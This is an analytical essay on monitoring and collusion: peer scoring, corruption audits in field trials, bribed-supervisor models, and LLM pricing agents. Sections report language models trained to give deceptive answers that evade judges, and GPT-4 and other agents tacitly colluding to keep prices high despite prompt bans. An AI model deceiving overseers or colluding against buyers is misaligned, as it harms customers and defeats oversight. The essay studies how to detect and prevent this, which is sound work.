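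Even when all this holds, there are equilibria other than honesty. Suppose agent 1 always reports "high" and agent 2 always reports "low", whatever their signals. Agent 1 scores 1/9 and would score −1 if it switched. Agent 2 scores 1 and would score 7/9 if it switched. Neither gains by switching, although the reports now contain no information and the job never goes ahead. Agent 2 even scores more than the 2/3 it would average under honest reporting. A human who kept records would notice that agent 2 reports "low" every time, when low signals should come up only a quarter of the time, but subtler patterns would be harder to spot.

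### A test on language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer scoring to train and evaluate language models. Their version doesn't require the centre to know what the participants believe. Instead, a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, both before and after it reads another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert has read then receives

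score = log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading)

For example, an answer that raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60% scores about 1.1, and one that lowers it from 20% to 10% scores about −0.7. If the participants and the expert all share the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. This removes agent 2's reason to prefer the useless equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty remains approximately optimal when beliefs differ, as long as there are enough participants and experts and both groups come from the same varied population.

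In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters and the training never used the correct answers. Training on the verdicts of a model that judged the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

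Peer scoring worked best with a weak expert. Direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scores still exposed deception by models more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can't solve a problem relies more on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more noticeably.

A strong expert can make the scores misleading. In another comparison, scores from an expert with half a billion parameters had a correlation of 0.19 with whether answers were correct, but with a 7-billion-parameter expert the correlation was −0.16. Across topics in mathematics, average scores rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.80), but in the humanities they were almost unrelated to it (0.02), and in general knowledge they fell as accuracy rose (−0.56). A centre therefore needs some questions with known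 answers to check whether its expert works on the subject at hand.

The scores can also favour deceptive participants. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, they outscored honest participants once two of the four were deceptive. A much smaller expert resisted this better, but as with rewards for agreement, the centre still has to check a sample of answers itself.

### Audits and village meetings in Indonesia

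The best-known experiment comparing central audits with local monitoring took place in 608 Javanese villages that were about to build a road. A national programme gave each village about $8,800, and an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. The team had to account for its spending at three open meetings, and it received each further instalment only after a meeting approved its accounts. Only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, mostly from the local elite.

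Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, randomly varied the chance of a government audit and the invitations to village meetings. In 283 villages, the team learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come, while elsewhere the chance was about 4%. Separately, researchers distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings in each of 401 villages. In about half of these, they attached anonymous comment forms and read out a summary of the replies at the meeting.

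To measure theft, engineers dug ten samples out of each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears when nobody steals any.

On average, about 24% of the money was missing. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, certain audits reduced the figure from 27.7% to 19.2%. The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting, or 40%, and villagers became more likely to discuss corruption. But neither the invitations nor the comment forms measurably reduced missing spending overall.

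The measurement is unusually good because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how corrupt the project was. It also shows how much the audits missed. Auditors found violations in 90% of the villages they visited, but nearly all were procedural, and almost a fifth of the money still disappeared. Project officials' relatives also got more of the project jobs in audited villages, so some officials may have replaced theft with favouritism.

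### Who has a reason to report

Invitations substantially reduced the amount missing from wages but not from materials, which made up three-quarters of spending. Olken attributes this to free-riding. A worker who isn't paid loses his own wage, so he has a strong reason to complain. But if thieves take 24% of an $8,800 grant, the loss is less than a dollar for each adult in the village, and few people will confront a powerful neighbour over that amount.

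The difference may arise partly because workers know what they were paid, whereas Olken's engineers had to dig up the road to find out how much rock was in it.

Local elites also interfered. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. When the researchers distributed comment forms through neighbourhood heads, the forms had no effect on missing spending, probably because too many went to the officials' supporters. Missing spending fell in some cases when schoolchildren took the forms home instead.

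A trial in Ethiopia tried to remove several of these obstacles at once. Kahsay and Bulte (2021), in *Internal versus top-down monitoring in community resource management*, studied groups of up to 30 members who share the right to use a block of state forest. The groups' leaders often take more than their share of the benefits. The researchers assigned the area's groups at random to one of four arrangements:

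- government officials monitored the leaders and could remove the worst;
- government officials monitored the leaders and rewarded the best;
- members monitored their own leader and could vote to remove him;
- nothing changed.

The members who monitored their leaders received training and materials, and each group assigned much of the work to specific people so that members wouldn't leave it to one another, but monitoring by members had no detectable effect on average income. Monitoring by officials who could remove leaders raised members' income and consumption and reduced inequality, while monitoring with rewards did not.

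The average again combines groups with different results. Monitoring by members did help in groups where the forest provided an important part of people's income, while monitoring by officials was particularly effective where it did not. This fits Olken's explanation, since people who depend on the forest lose more when a leader steals from it. But the researchers could not assign that dependence at random, so the two kinds of group may differ in other ways. Kahsay and Bulte also warn that, with only 132 groups in the area, the trial may have missed some real effects.

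### Whether a report leads to action

Good information is of little use if the person who receives it can ignore it. *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability* (Buntaine and Daniels, 2020) tested whether reports from residents would move senior officials to act. The study covered 91 villages around Bwindi National Park in Uganda. The park gives each village about $1,300 a year from its entrance fees for a local project. The money first passes through two levels of local government, and park officials had once estimated that as much as 80% was diverted.

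In 46 of the villages, residents received regular phone messages about which project the park had approved and how much money it had allocated, along with questions about how the work was going. The researchers combined the answers into four monthly reports and marked every village where most respondents described a problem. The park's chief warden certified the reports and had his staff deliver them by hand to the top administrator of each of the three districts, who could block spending and discipline the officials responsible. Residents of the other 45 villages received messages about health.

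The reports made no detectable difference. Field inspections found that projects in the 46 villages were no more complete than elsewhere, and residents were no more satisfied. Inaccurate reports were probably not the reason, because a joint check in ten villages found that residents had described the delays correctly. All three administrators told the researchers that they had not seen the reports, but the wildlife authority insisted that it had delivered and explained them, and that the administrators had acknowledged receiving them. Buntaine and Daniels suspect that the administrators avoided the reports because knowing about a problem would have obliged them to deal with it.

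In three cases, residents learned from the phone messages how much money their village was due and went as a group to complain in person. Officials were then dismissed, transferred or disciplined. The written reports had described the same three projects, so the difference was that the administrators could no longer claim ignorance. These three cases came to light in interviews and are weak evidence, but they suggest that telling residents what they are owed may achieve more than collecting their opinions.

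In *Combining Top-Down and Bottom-Up Accountability*, Serra (2012) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants played public officials who could ask citizens for bribes. She compared three conditions: no monitoring, a low chance of an audit, and a system in which a citizen's complaint created the same low chance of an audit. She found that the third system, which combined complaints with audits, could be highly effective at reducing bribery.

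This is more than the deterrence condition predicts. If the chance of an audit is 4% and half of the citizens complain, an official who demands a bribe faces only a 2% risk in the combined system. Something besides the expected penalty must therefore deter officials, and they may dislike being reported. The experiment also guaranteed the link between complaints and audits, which was missing in Uganda.

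### Can audits discourage local monitoring?

A villager who knows that professional auditors are coming may see little point in attending a meeting. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, a working paper that reanalyses Olken's data, suggest that this is why the invitations seemed to fail. The average shares of missing spending in their paper show the pattern:

| | Audit unlikely (4%) | Audit certain |
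|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Invitations sent through schools reduced missing spending by nine percentage points where an audit was unlikely, nearly as much as an audit did, but had no effect where an audit was certain. Invitations sent through neighbourhood heads made little difference in either case.

People's behaviour at the meetings supports the same conclusion. In villages where an audit was not certain, people were about 5% more likely to attend, 14% more likely to raise problems with the project and 27% more likely to raise corruption. The meetings were also more than twice as likely to take serious action, such as replacing a supplier or an official. However, people in audited villages may have complained less about theft partly because there was less of it.

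Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small for this purpose. Missing spending varied so much between villages that chance would typically shift a comparison between two groups of 100 by about 5 percentage points. Testing whether audits crowd out local monitoring requires comparing two such differences, and chance would typically shift that result by about 7 points. The effect of about ten points is therefore plausible but far from certain. The data also cannot show whether local monitoring makes auditors more or less useful when the auditors respond to it, because these auditors came regardless of what the villagers did.

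Evidence from Ethiopia suggests the opposite. *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management* (Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues, 2023) examined the condition of the forest under the same kinds of monitoring and found that monitoring by officials protected it, while extra monitoring by members did not. The study also found that when officials watched the leaders, the leaders worked harder to protect the forest, and ordinary members then did more as well.

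The two findings can both be true because the local people were doing different work. Villagers at the Indonesian meetings were looking for theft, which the auditors would do for them, while members in Ethiopia patrolled the forest, which officials could not do. Patrols are also more worthwhile if the leader isn't selling the timber. Central audits are therefore most likely to discourage local effort when auditors and local people do the same job.

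### Did Olken's audits work through the villagers?

The political scientist Jonathan Fox has argued that the audits in the Indonesian experiment worked through the community. The auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting, so officials may have feared their neighbours more than the government. Many readers instead take the experiment as evidence for central control and against local control.

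Olken considers social sanctions more important than the threat of criminal charges. The government rarely prosecuted village officials, and the auditors seldom found enough evidence for a prosecution. More often, officials who had stolen money had to return it in public, which could damage their standing in the village.

If it was villagers who punished officials, though, involving more of them should have made the audits more effective. In the table above, missing spending in audited villages was about the same with and without invitations. This is an imperfect test, because the invitations were for the regular meetings and the auditors presented their findings at special ones. Officials also had reason to fear the centre, since a bad audit could cost the village future grants.

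The Ethiopian trial gives another reason to doubt that publicity is enough. Groups there could hear the monitoring results at their general assembly, but members' income rose only when officials could remove leaders, and not when they just gave rewards.

The Indonesian experiment can't settle the question, because every audited village got both an audit and a public reading. Separating their effects would have required some villages where the auditors reported only to the government. But Fox's account is probably at least half right. The auditors brought evidence that villagers couldn't easily collect, and the villagers supplied part of the punishment. This reverses the usual assumption that local people have the information and the centre has the sanctions. A centre should find out whether its own system lacks information or sanctions before it decides what to add.

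### Reputation that agents learn by themselves

Nodes can also punish each other without a centre by refusing to cooperate with nodes that have a bad reputation. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates ten agents that meet in random pairs. In the main game, one agent can give up 0.3 of reward to give the other 0.5. Each agent rates all the others between −1 and 1 and shares its ratings with its neighbours in a network. The agents have to learn from their own rewards how to rate others and how to act on the ratings.

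Agents that used both gossip and their own experience learned to cooperate. Without gossip, they cooperated much less, because news of bad behaviour spread slowly. Without direct experience, cooperation never developed, because the ratings no longer reflected what agents had done. Gossip is valuable only if somebody observes actual behaviour, and in a larger system an auditor could do this.

However, the simulation has no auditor, and its ten agents play simple games with known payoffs. Song (2026), in *Designing Incentives for Networked Multi-agent Systems*, describes combining central rules with cooperation that agents learn for themselves as a promising research area, so designers do not yet have much to rely on.

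### When it is worth combining the two

Local monitoring can be cheap. In Indonesia, the researchers printed invitations and gave each village $5 to $8 per meeting for extra snacks. Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that local monitoring alone was almost three times as cost-effective as audits alone. On a grant of $8,800, reducing missing spending by nine percentage points saves roughly $800. But in villages that were certain to be audited, the same invitations saved nothing. A centre that can audit every node thoroughly therefore has little reason to pay for local monitoring as well. Local monitoring is much more useful when the centre can audit only 4% of its nodes, because it can reduce losses in the other 96%.

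The people who report must see something that auditors would miss, and it must matter to them personally. The centre can help by telling them what they are owed, as the phone messages did in Uganda. It could also offer them a share of any money it recovers, but this would give them a reason to invent complaints. If nobody local can observe the violation or loses much from it, the money is better spent on auditors.

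Reports also have to reach the centre without passing through the people they concern. The centre can test whether they do by collecting reports through two channels, such as schools and neighbourhood heads, in randomly chosen places. If one channel produces far fewer complaints, someone may be filtering them. Peer scores can encourage honesty where the centre can't check every report, but they fail when reporters coordinate their lies.

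Finally, the centre should decide in advance how it will respond to reports. For example, it could promise to audit every village where most respondents describe a problem, and publish the list of those villages so that no official can claim not to have seen it. It should also audit some nodes at random, both to catch those that have silenced their neighbours and to check whether complaints really point to cheats. If complaints named honest and dishonest suppliers equally often, 50 audits based on them would still catch only five cheats, and the money spent collecting the complaints would be wasted.

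None of these field trials tested the use of reports to direct audits. Olken's auditors visited every village they had promised to visit, whatever the residents said. The Ugandan administrators had not promised to act on the reports, and each Ethiopian group received only one kind of monitoring. A centre that wants to direct its audits this way should therefore try it first in a randomly chosen part of its network and measure the results independently, as Olken did by having the roads dug up.

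## Preventing collusion among nodes and monitors

A rule that prevents any node from gaining by lying alone can still let two nodes gain by lying together. A monitor can also collude with a node by taking a bribe to withhold a report that would cost the node money.

### Joint misreporting

In the earlier example of buying two parts from nodes A, B and C, whose costs are 3, 5 and 9, A and B win under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule and receive 9 each, because C's reported cost sets the price. If C reports 15 instead, A and B receive 15 each, a combined increase of 12 that the three could share. C loses nothing by lying, since it wasn't going to sell anything. A could pay C 2 to do it and still be 4 better off, while B would gain 6 without knowing about the deal.

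The deal is also easy to keep, because neither A nor C can gain by changing its own report. Only A has a reason to break the deal, by not paying.

If the centre instead paid each winner what it asked for, A and B would have to ask for nearly 15 to profit from the deal. C could then ask for 14, win an order and earn 5, so it would want at least 5 to stay out. A price that doesn't depend on a node's own report therefore makes honesty safe for a single node but also makes a cartel more stable. Mookherjee likewise notes that a second-price auction gives suppliers a strong incentive to agree secretly on higher cost reports.

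A price ceiling limits the damage. With a ceiling of 12, A and B receive at most 12 each, so C's lie brings in 6 instead of 12. A ceiling of 9 would remove the gain altogether, but the centre doesn't know that C's cost is 9. If it guesses too low, it may go without a part it needs.

The partners can also lie to each other. C might tell A that its cost is really 4, so that the deal would make it give up an order, and ask for more money. A can't check this. A side contract therefore has to give its members a reason to be honest with each other and leave each of them better off than refusing, just as the centre's mechanism does. Most models assume that colluders keep their promises because they will meet again, a justification that Mookherjee calls "handwaving". A centre can make such deals harder by bringing in new bidders and not telling bidders who the others are.

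### A node and its supervisor

Jean Tirole published the standard model of a bribed supervisor in 1986. In this model, a node's output is its productivity plus its effort. Suppose productivity is equally likely to be 100 (a bad year) or 112 (a good year), and effort e costs the node e²/72. The best effort is then 36, which costs the node 18, and output is 136 in a bad year and 148 in a good one.

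The centre sees only the output. If it pays 18 for an output of 136, the node can produce that much in a good year with an effort of 24, which costs it only 8, and keep the other 10. To get 148 in a good year, the centre must therefore pay 28, of which 10 is information rent.

Now the centre hires a supervisor. Half the time he finds proof of what kind of year it is, and otherwise he finds nothing. He can hide proof but can't forge it. If he is honest, the centre only needs to pay him a fixed salary, and whenever he proves that the year is good, it pays the node 18 instead of 28.

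But the node would pay up to 10 to keep that proof hidden, and a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by accepting. Tirole assumes that the two can make a binding deal at no cost. To prevent such a deal, the centre has to pay the supervisor at least 10 whenever he proves a good year.

The centre now pays the 10 to the supervisor instead of the node, so whether it saves anything depends on how the supervisor feels about risk. He proves a good year one year in four, so the reward is worth 2.5 a year to him on average. If he cares only about his average income, he will accept a salary that is 2.5 lower, and the threat of bribery costs the centre nothing. A risk-averse supervisor will accept only a smaller cut. If he cares only about his worst year, he will accept no cut, and proof of a good year is worthless to the centre.

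The centre can also reduce the rent itself by asking for less effort when the node claims a bad year and the supervisor has found nothing. The node then gains less by pretending, so it has less to offer as a bribe:

| Effort asked for in an unproven bad year | Node's rent, and smallest reward for the supervisor | Value lost in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10 | 0 |
| 24 | 6 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 8 |

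With these numbers, the centre should ask for 24 if the supervisor is honest or doesn't mind risk, because even then the lower rent is worth the lost output. If the supervisor will bear no risk, the centre should ask for only 12. The possibility of bribery thus weakens the node's incentives even though no bribe is paid.

Even this most cautious supervisor may be worth hiring if his salary is low enough, because he can also prove that a year was bad. When he does, the centre can safely ask for the full effort of 36. The node has no reason to suppress this proof, and Mookherjee describes the supervisor in this role as the node's advocate.

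A node can also pay a supervisor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. Suppose the centre asks for an effort of 36, looking costs the supervisor 0.5 a year, and the node and supervisor make their deal before they know what kind of year it will be. The node expects to lose 2.5 if the supervisor looks, so it will pay up to that much. With a reward of 10, the supervisor expects only 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 from looking, so he takes the node's money. The reward has to rise to 12 to prevent this. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the centre can ignore such deals when supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up.

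### When the supervisor can forge his report

The centre can't verify many of the supervisor's reports. In an earlier working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) gives the example of an engineer who checks a sample of a worker's pieces for faults. The centre can't judge the quality itself, and the engineer can always report fewer faults than he found.

A fixed salary makes the engineer report a worker's faults honestly, provided the two cannot secretly exchange money. If they can, and the centre pays the worker less for each reported fault, they do best to report no faults and share the money, which makes the engineer's reports worthless. Paying the engineer for each fault he reports would not help if he can also invent faults, because he would then have a reason to accuse good workers.

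One remedy for collusion between an engineer and a supervisor is to make part of the engineer's pay depend on something neither of them records, such as how many pieces customers return. The supervisor's unverifiable reports may also keep some value, because bribery is harder than the simplest models assume. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that such reports remain useful if the two have to bargain without knowing everything about each other.

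Tirole expects most bribes inside organisations to be favours instead of cash. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a French public agency and the state tobacco monopoly as evidence that coalitions between supervisors and workers exist. Foremen there usually sided with their workers and revealed little about their shops. This is evidence that foremen withheld information, but not necessarily that they were bribed, since a foreman may simply like the people he works with.

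Tirole argues that long relationships help coalitions survive because favours take time to return. He suggests that this may be why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. However, rotation brings in supervisors who know less about where to look.

### Who bargains with whom

Delegation might seem a natural answer to collusion. If two nodes will make private deals anyway, the centre could contract with one and let it deal openly with the other.

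*Collusion and Delegation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) tests this idea in a model with two nodes whose contributions the centre needs in fixed proportions. Each node's cost is either high or low. If the centre can use everything the nodes tell it, collusion does no harm, whether the centre deals with both nodes directly or delegates to one of them. Delegation works better if the centre has to treat the nodes alike, either for fairness or because it can track only the total cost they report. Preventing collusion requires treating the nodes differently, and delegation still does this because it puts one node in charge of the other.

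The result depends on an assumption about bargaining. Laffont and Martimort assume that the nodes collude as equals when the centre contracts with both, but that the boss makes the subordinate a take-it-or-leave-it offer when the centre delegates. Mookherjee objects that a hidden deal need not follow the official chain of command. Two nodes that belong to the same trade association, for instance, might split the proceeds equally whatever contracts the centre signs.

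Most later models therefore let the same node make the offer under both arrangements. Delegation then can't be better than contracting with everyone, because the centre could copy delegation by offering the subordinate an empty contract. The centre may do better by offering him a real one. In the earlier example, the manager received 1.5 per part and offered his supplier only 1.25. If head office is willing to buy from the supplier directly at 1.5, the supplier can refuse the low offer. A direct contract gives the weaker party an alternative, which limits what the stronger party can extract.

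How well delegating to a supervisor works depends on details that a real centre could hardly know. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that it does exactly as well as contracting with everyone when the node has two possible costs. Görkem Celik found that it does worse with three possible costs and a different kind of supervisor. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, studied hidden effort instead of hidden costs. Their agents can't lose more than they own, so how they divide the proceeds affects how hard they work, and the centre must account for that division in its contracts.

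In a 2009 paper, Alberto Motta proposed letting the node opt out of supervision by admitting its true costs. With the right menu of contracts, this option eliminates the entire loss from collusion, regardless of who has more bargaining power. But the node and the supervisor must decide whether to join the scheme before they can talk to each other, a condition that is unlikely to hold if they already work together.

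Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, concluded that collusion typically widens the range of cases in which delegation works as well as any other arrangement. By 2009 he was more cautious, writing that "the dust is yet to settle". In practice, a centre that plans to delegate to prevent collusion should first ask whom the weaker party could turn to if it refused a bad deal.

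### Outside auditors and overlapping supervisors

Heavier penalties, which make rare audits effective against a single node, can make collusion worse. Suppose an auditor finds proof that a supplier skipped a safety test, for which the fine is 200. The supplier will pay up to 200 to keep the auditor quiet. If the centre raises the fine to 2,000, the supplier will pay up to 2,000, so the centre must also raise the auditor's reward for reporting the violation. It can fund that reward from the fine, but if the punishment is closure or dismissal, it has to find the money elsewhere.

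*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) shows that when auditors can collude, the harshest possible deterrence is not the best policy, even if punishments have no upper limit and audits are free. It also compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but never do. The best contract may use internal auditors routinely and external ones at random.

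For example, suppose a node would gain 10 if its internal auditor suppressed some evidence, and external auditors recheck one case in five and always find the truth. Suppression is then worth only 8 to the node on average, because the external auditors will expose the evidence a fifth of the time. If the internal auditor loses 40 when they do, his expected loss is also 8, so the node has nothing to gain by bribing him. The centre can therefore prevent this collusion without rewarding each disclosure or externally auditing every case.

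Preventing all bribery is not always worthwhile. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider a centre that can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. Suppose 100 auditors each hold evidence worth 10 to the centre, and ten of them would sell it. Paying a reward of 10 for each disclosure would prevent the bribery but cost 1,000, with 900 going to auditors who would have disclosed the evidence anyway. Without the reward, the centre loses ten auditors' evidence, worth 100, which is the better choice if it can't lower salaries to offset the rewards. But nodes that expect to meet a dishonest auditor occasionally are also less afraid of breaking the rules, and the centre has to add the resulting loss to the 100.

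A centre that has no incorruptible auditor can give two supervisors overlapping areas. If both hold proof that a node had a good year, the centre can offer 10 to either one who reveals what the other has hidden. To keep both silent, the node would then have to offer them 10 each, or 20 in total, but its rent is only 10. If both disclose the proof, the centre need not pay either a large reward.

This works only if the three can't trust one another. If they could make a binding agreement, they would all stay silent and share the 10. Peer scoring has the same weakness.

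The form of the overlap also affects how large a firm can grow. Mookherjee describes a model by Datta in which the centre compares audit reports from successive levels of a hierarchy. Contradictions become less likely to appear as the firm grows taller, so collusion limits its size. In a model by Tsumagari, neighbouring supervisors at the same level check each other, and the firm can keep growing wider without this problem.

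### Auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Until a trial in 2009, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so it could hire someone known to be lenient and had little need to offer a hidden bribe.

Under the rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

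Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system in 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to the plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
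- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others received 40,000 or 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, which makes sense because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

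Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Pollution also fell, which shows that the factories believed the new reports would have consequences.

The trial can't show which of the four changes produced the results. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee alone would still allow side payments, and repeat measurements alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. The bonus for accuracy seemed to help on its own, but the evidence for this is not experimental. The trial also lasted only two years, so auditors and factories had little time to develop new ways of colluding.

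### AI agents that set prices

Sellers can keep prices high without any agreement, which economists call *tacit collusion*. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at competitive prices and 15 if both charge more. A seller that undercuts the other earns 25 for one week, after which both go back to earning 10 for good. Undercutting therefore gains 10 once and loses 5 every week after that. If next week's income counts for at least two-thirds as much to the sellers as this week's, both keep their prices high. If the other seller takes two weeks to notice a price cut, next week's income must count for about 82% as much, so slow or poor information makes collusion harder.

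Language models appear to learn the same behaviour. In a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and given a record of past prices. They ended up charging more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to collude.

Tacit collusion does not require a large model. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) repeated much of this set-up with a reasoning model of 7 billion parameters. The agents initially believed that prices should be near the competitive level, but tacit collusion still developed. Adding random noise to the market did not prevent it and may have made it worse.

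*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested what breaks such collusion. Two patient language-model agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. When the agents had access to different data, the excess fell to 7%. When one of them was a simpler program that learns by trial and error, the two never coordinated for long. Increasing the number of agents from two to five delayed collusion and made it less robust, though three agents sometimes reached higher prices than two.

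A centre that buys from agents running on different language models has only a weak safeguard against collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing language models does not reliably disrupt collusion. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since two language models from different companies have far more in common than a language model and a trial-and-error program.

Prompt instructions have had mixed results. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the wording of the prompt changed how agents reasoned. With one prompt, they wrote more about keeping prices up and reacting to competitors, and with another, more about undercutting and trying new prices. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study in which an enforcement mechanism reduced collusion among agents, while a ban written only in the prompt did not.

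By contrast, the toner-buying models in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment mostly obeyed a bare rule, possibly because buying from an uncertified supplier is a single, recognisable violation. No single high price breaks a ban on collusion, so an agent can keep its prices high while following the ban as it understands it.

These experiments use simulated markets with few sellers and stable conditions, which make it easier to learn what a rival will do. They show that agents can collude without instructions, but the 22% is not a forecast for real markets. The most promising precautions for a centre that collects bids from AI agents are to hide rivals' past bids from each agent and to attach consequences to the prices themselves.

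### What collusion looks like in the data

In Gujarat, auditors reported an unusual number of readings just below the legal limit. As with the English waiting times, the cluster could have reflected real improvement, but repeat measurements showed that true emissions were typically higher. The researchers had to take these measurements soon after each audit because pollution also changes for reasons unrelated to false reporting.

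When suppliers collude, the losing bids may reveal more than the winning ones. In the purchase of two parts, A and B report their true costs, and only C's report is false. A loser that always bids far above the winners may be setting the price for them, or it may have high costs. The centre can compare C's bids with the prices C charges other customers, or check whether C reports a lower cost when its usual partners are absent. Suppliers that take turns winning also look suspicious, but a supplier that has just won a large order may be too busy to bid low for the next one.

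A supervisor who never finds anything may be corrupt, lazy or in charge of honest nodes. If his successor quickly finds old violations, the nodes were not honest. If the centre raises the reward for disclosure and disclosures increase, the supervisor may have been suppressing evidence, or he may just be looking harder now. External audits of cases he has already examined can distinguish these explanations if the centre finds out what evidence he had at the time.

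High prices that move together are the weakest sign of collusion, because competitors face the same costs for materials and energy. A price war after one seller's cut looks like punishment for breaking an agreement, but honest competitors also match price cuts. Collusion differs from honest competition in that each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate against a cut, and ordinary sales records don't show what sellers expect.

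The centre can test directly whether an AI agent punishes rivals for cutting prices, provided it controls the agent or can require access to it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* points out that researchers can return an agent to an earlier state, change one thing and run it again, which is impossible with people. The centre could show an agent the same market history twice, once with a rival's price cut and once without, and then observe how long the agent keeps its own price down. If the agent sets its price below the level that would earn it most that week and later returns to the old high price, it is probably punishing the rival. The agent's written reasoning may help to explain the response, but it is less reliable than the prices because it may not match what produced the choice.
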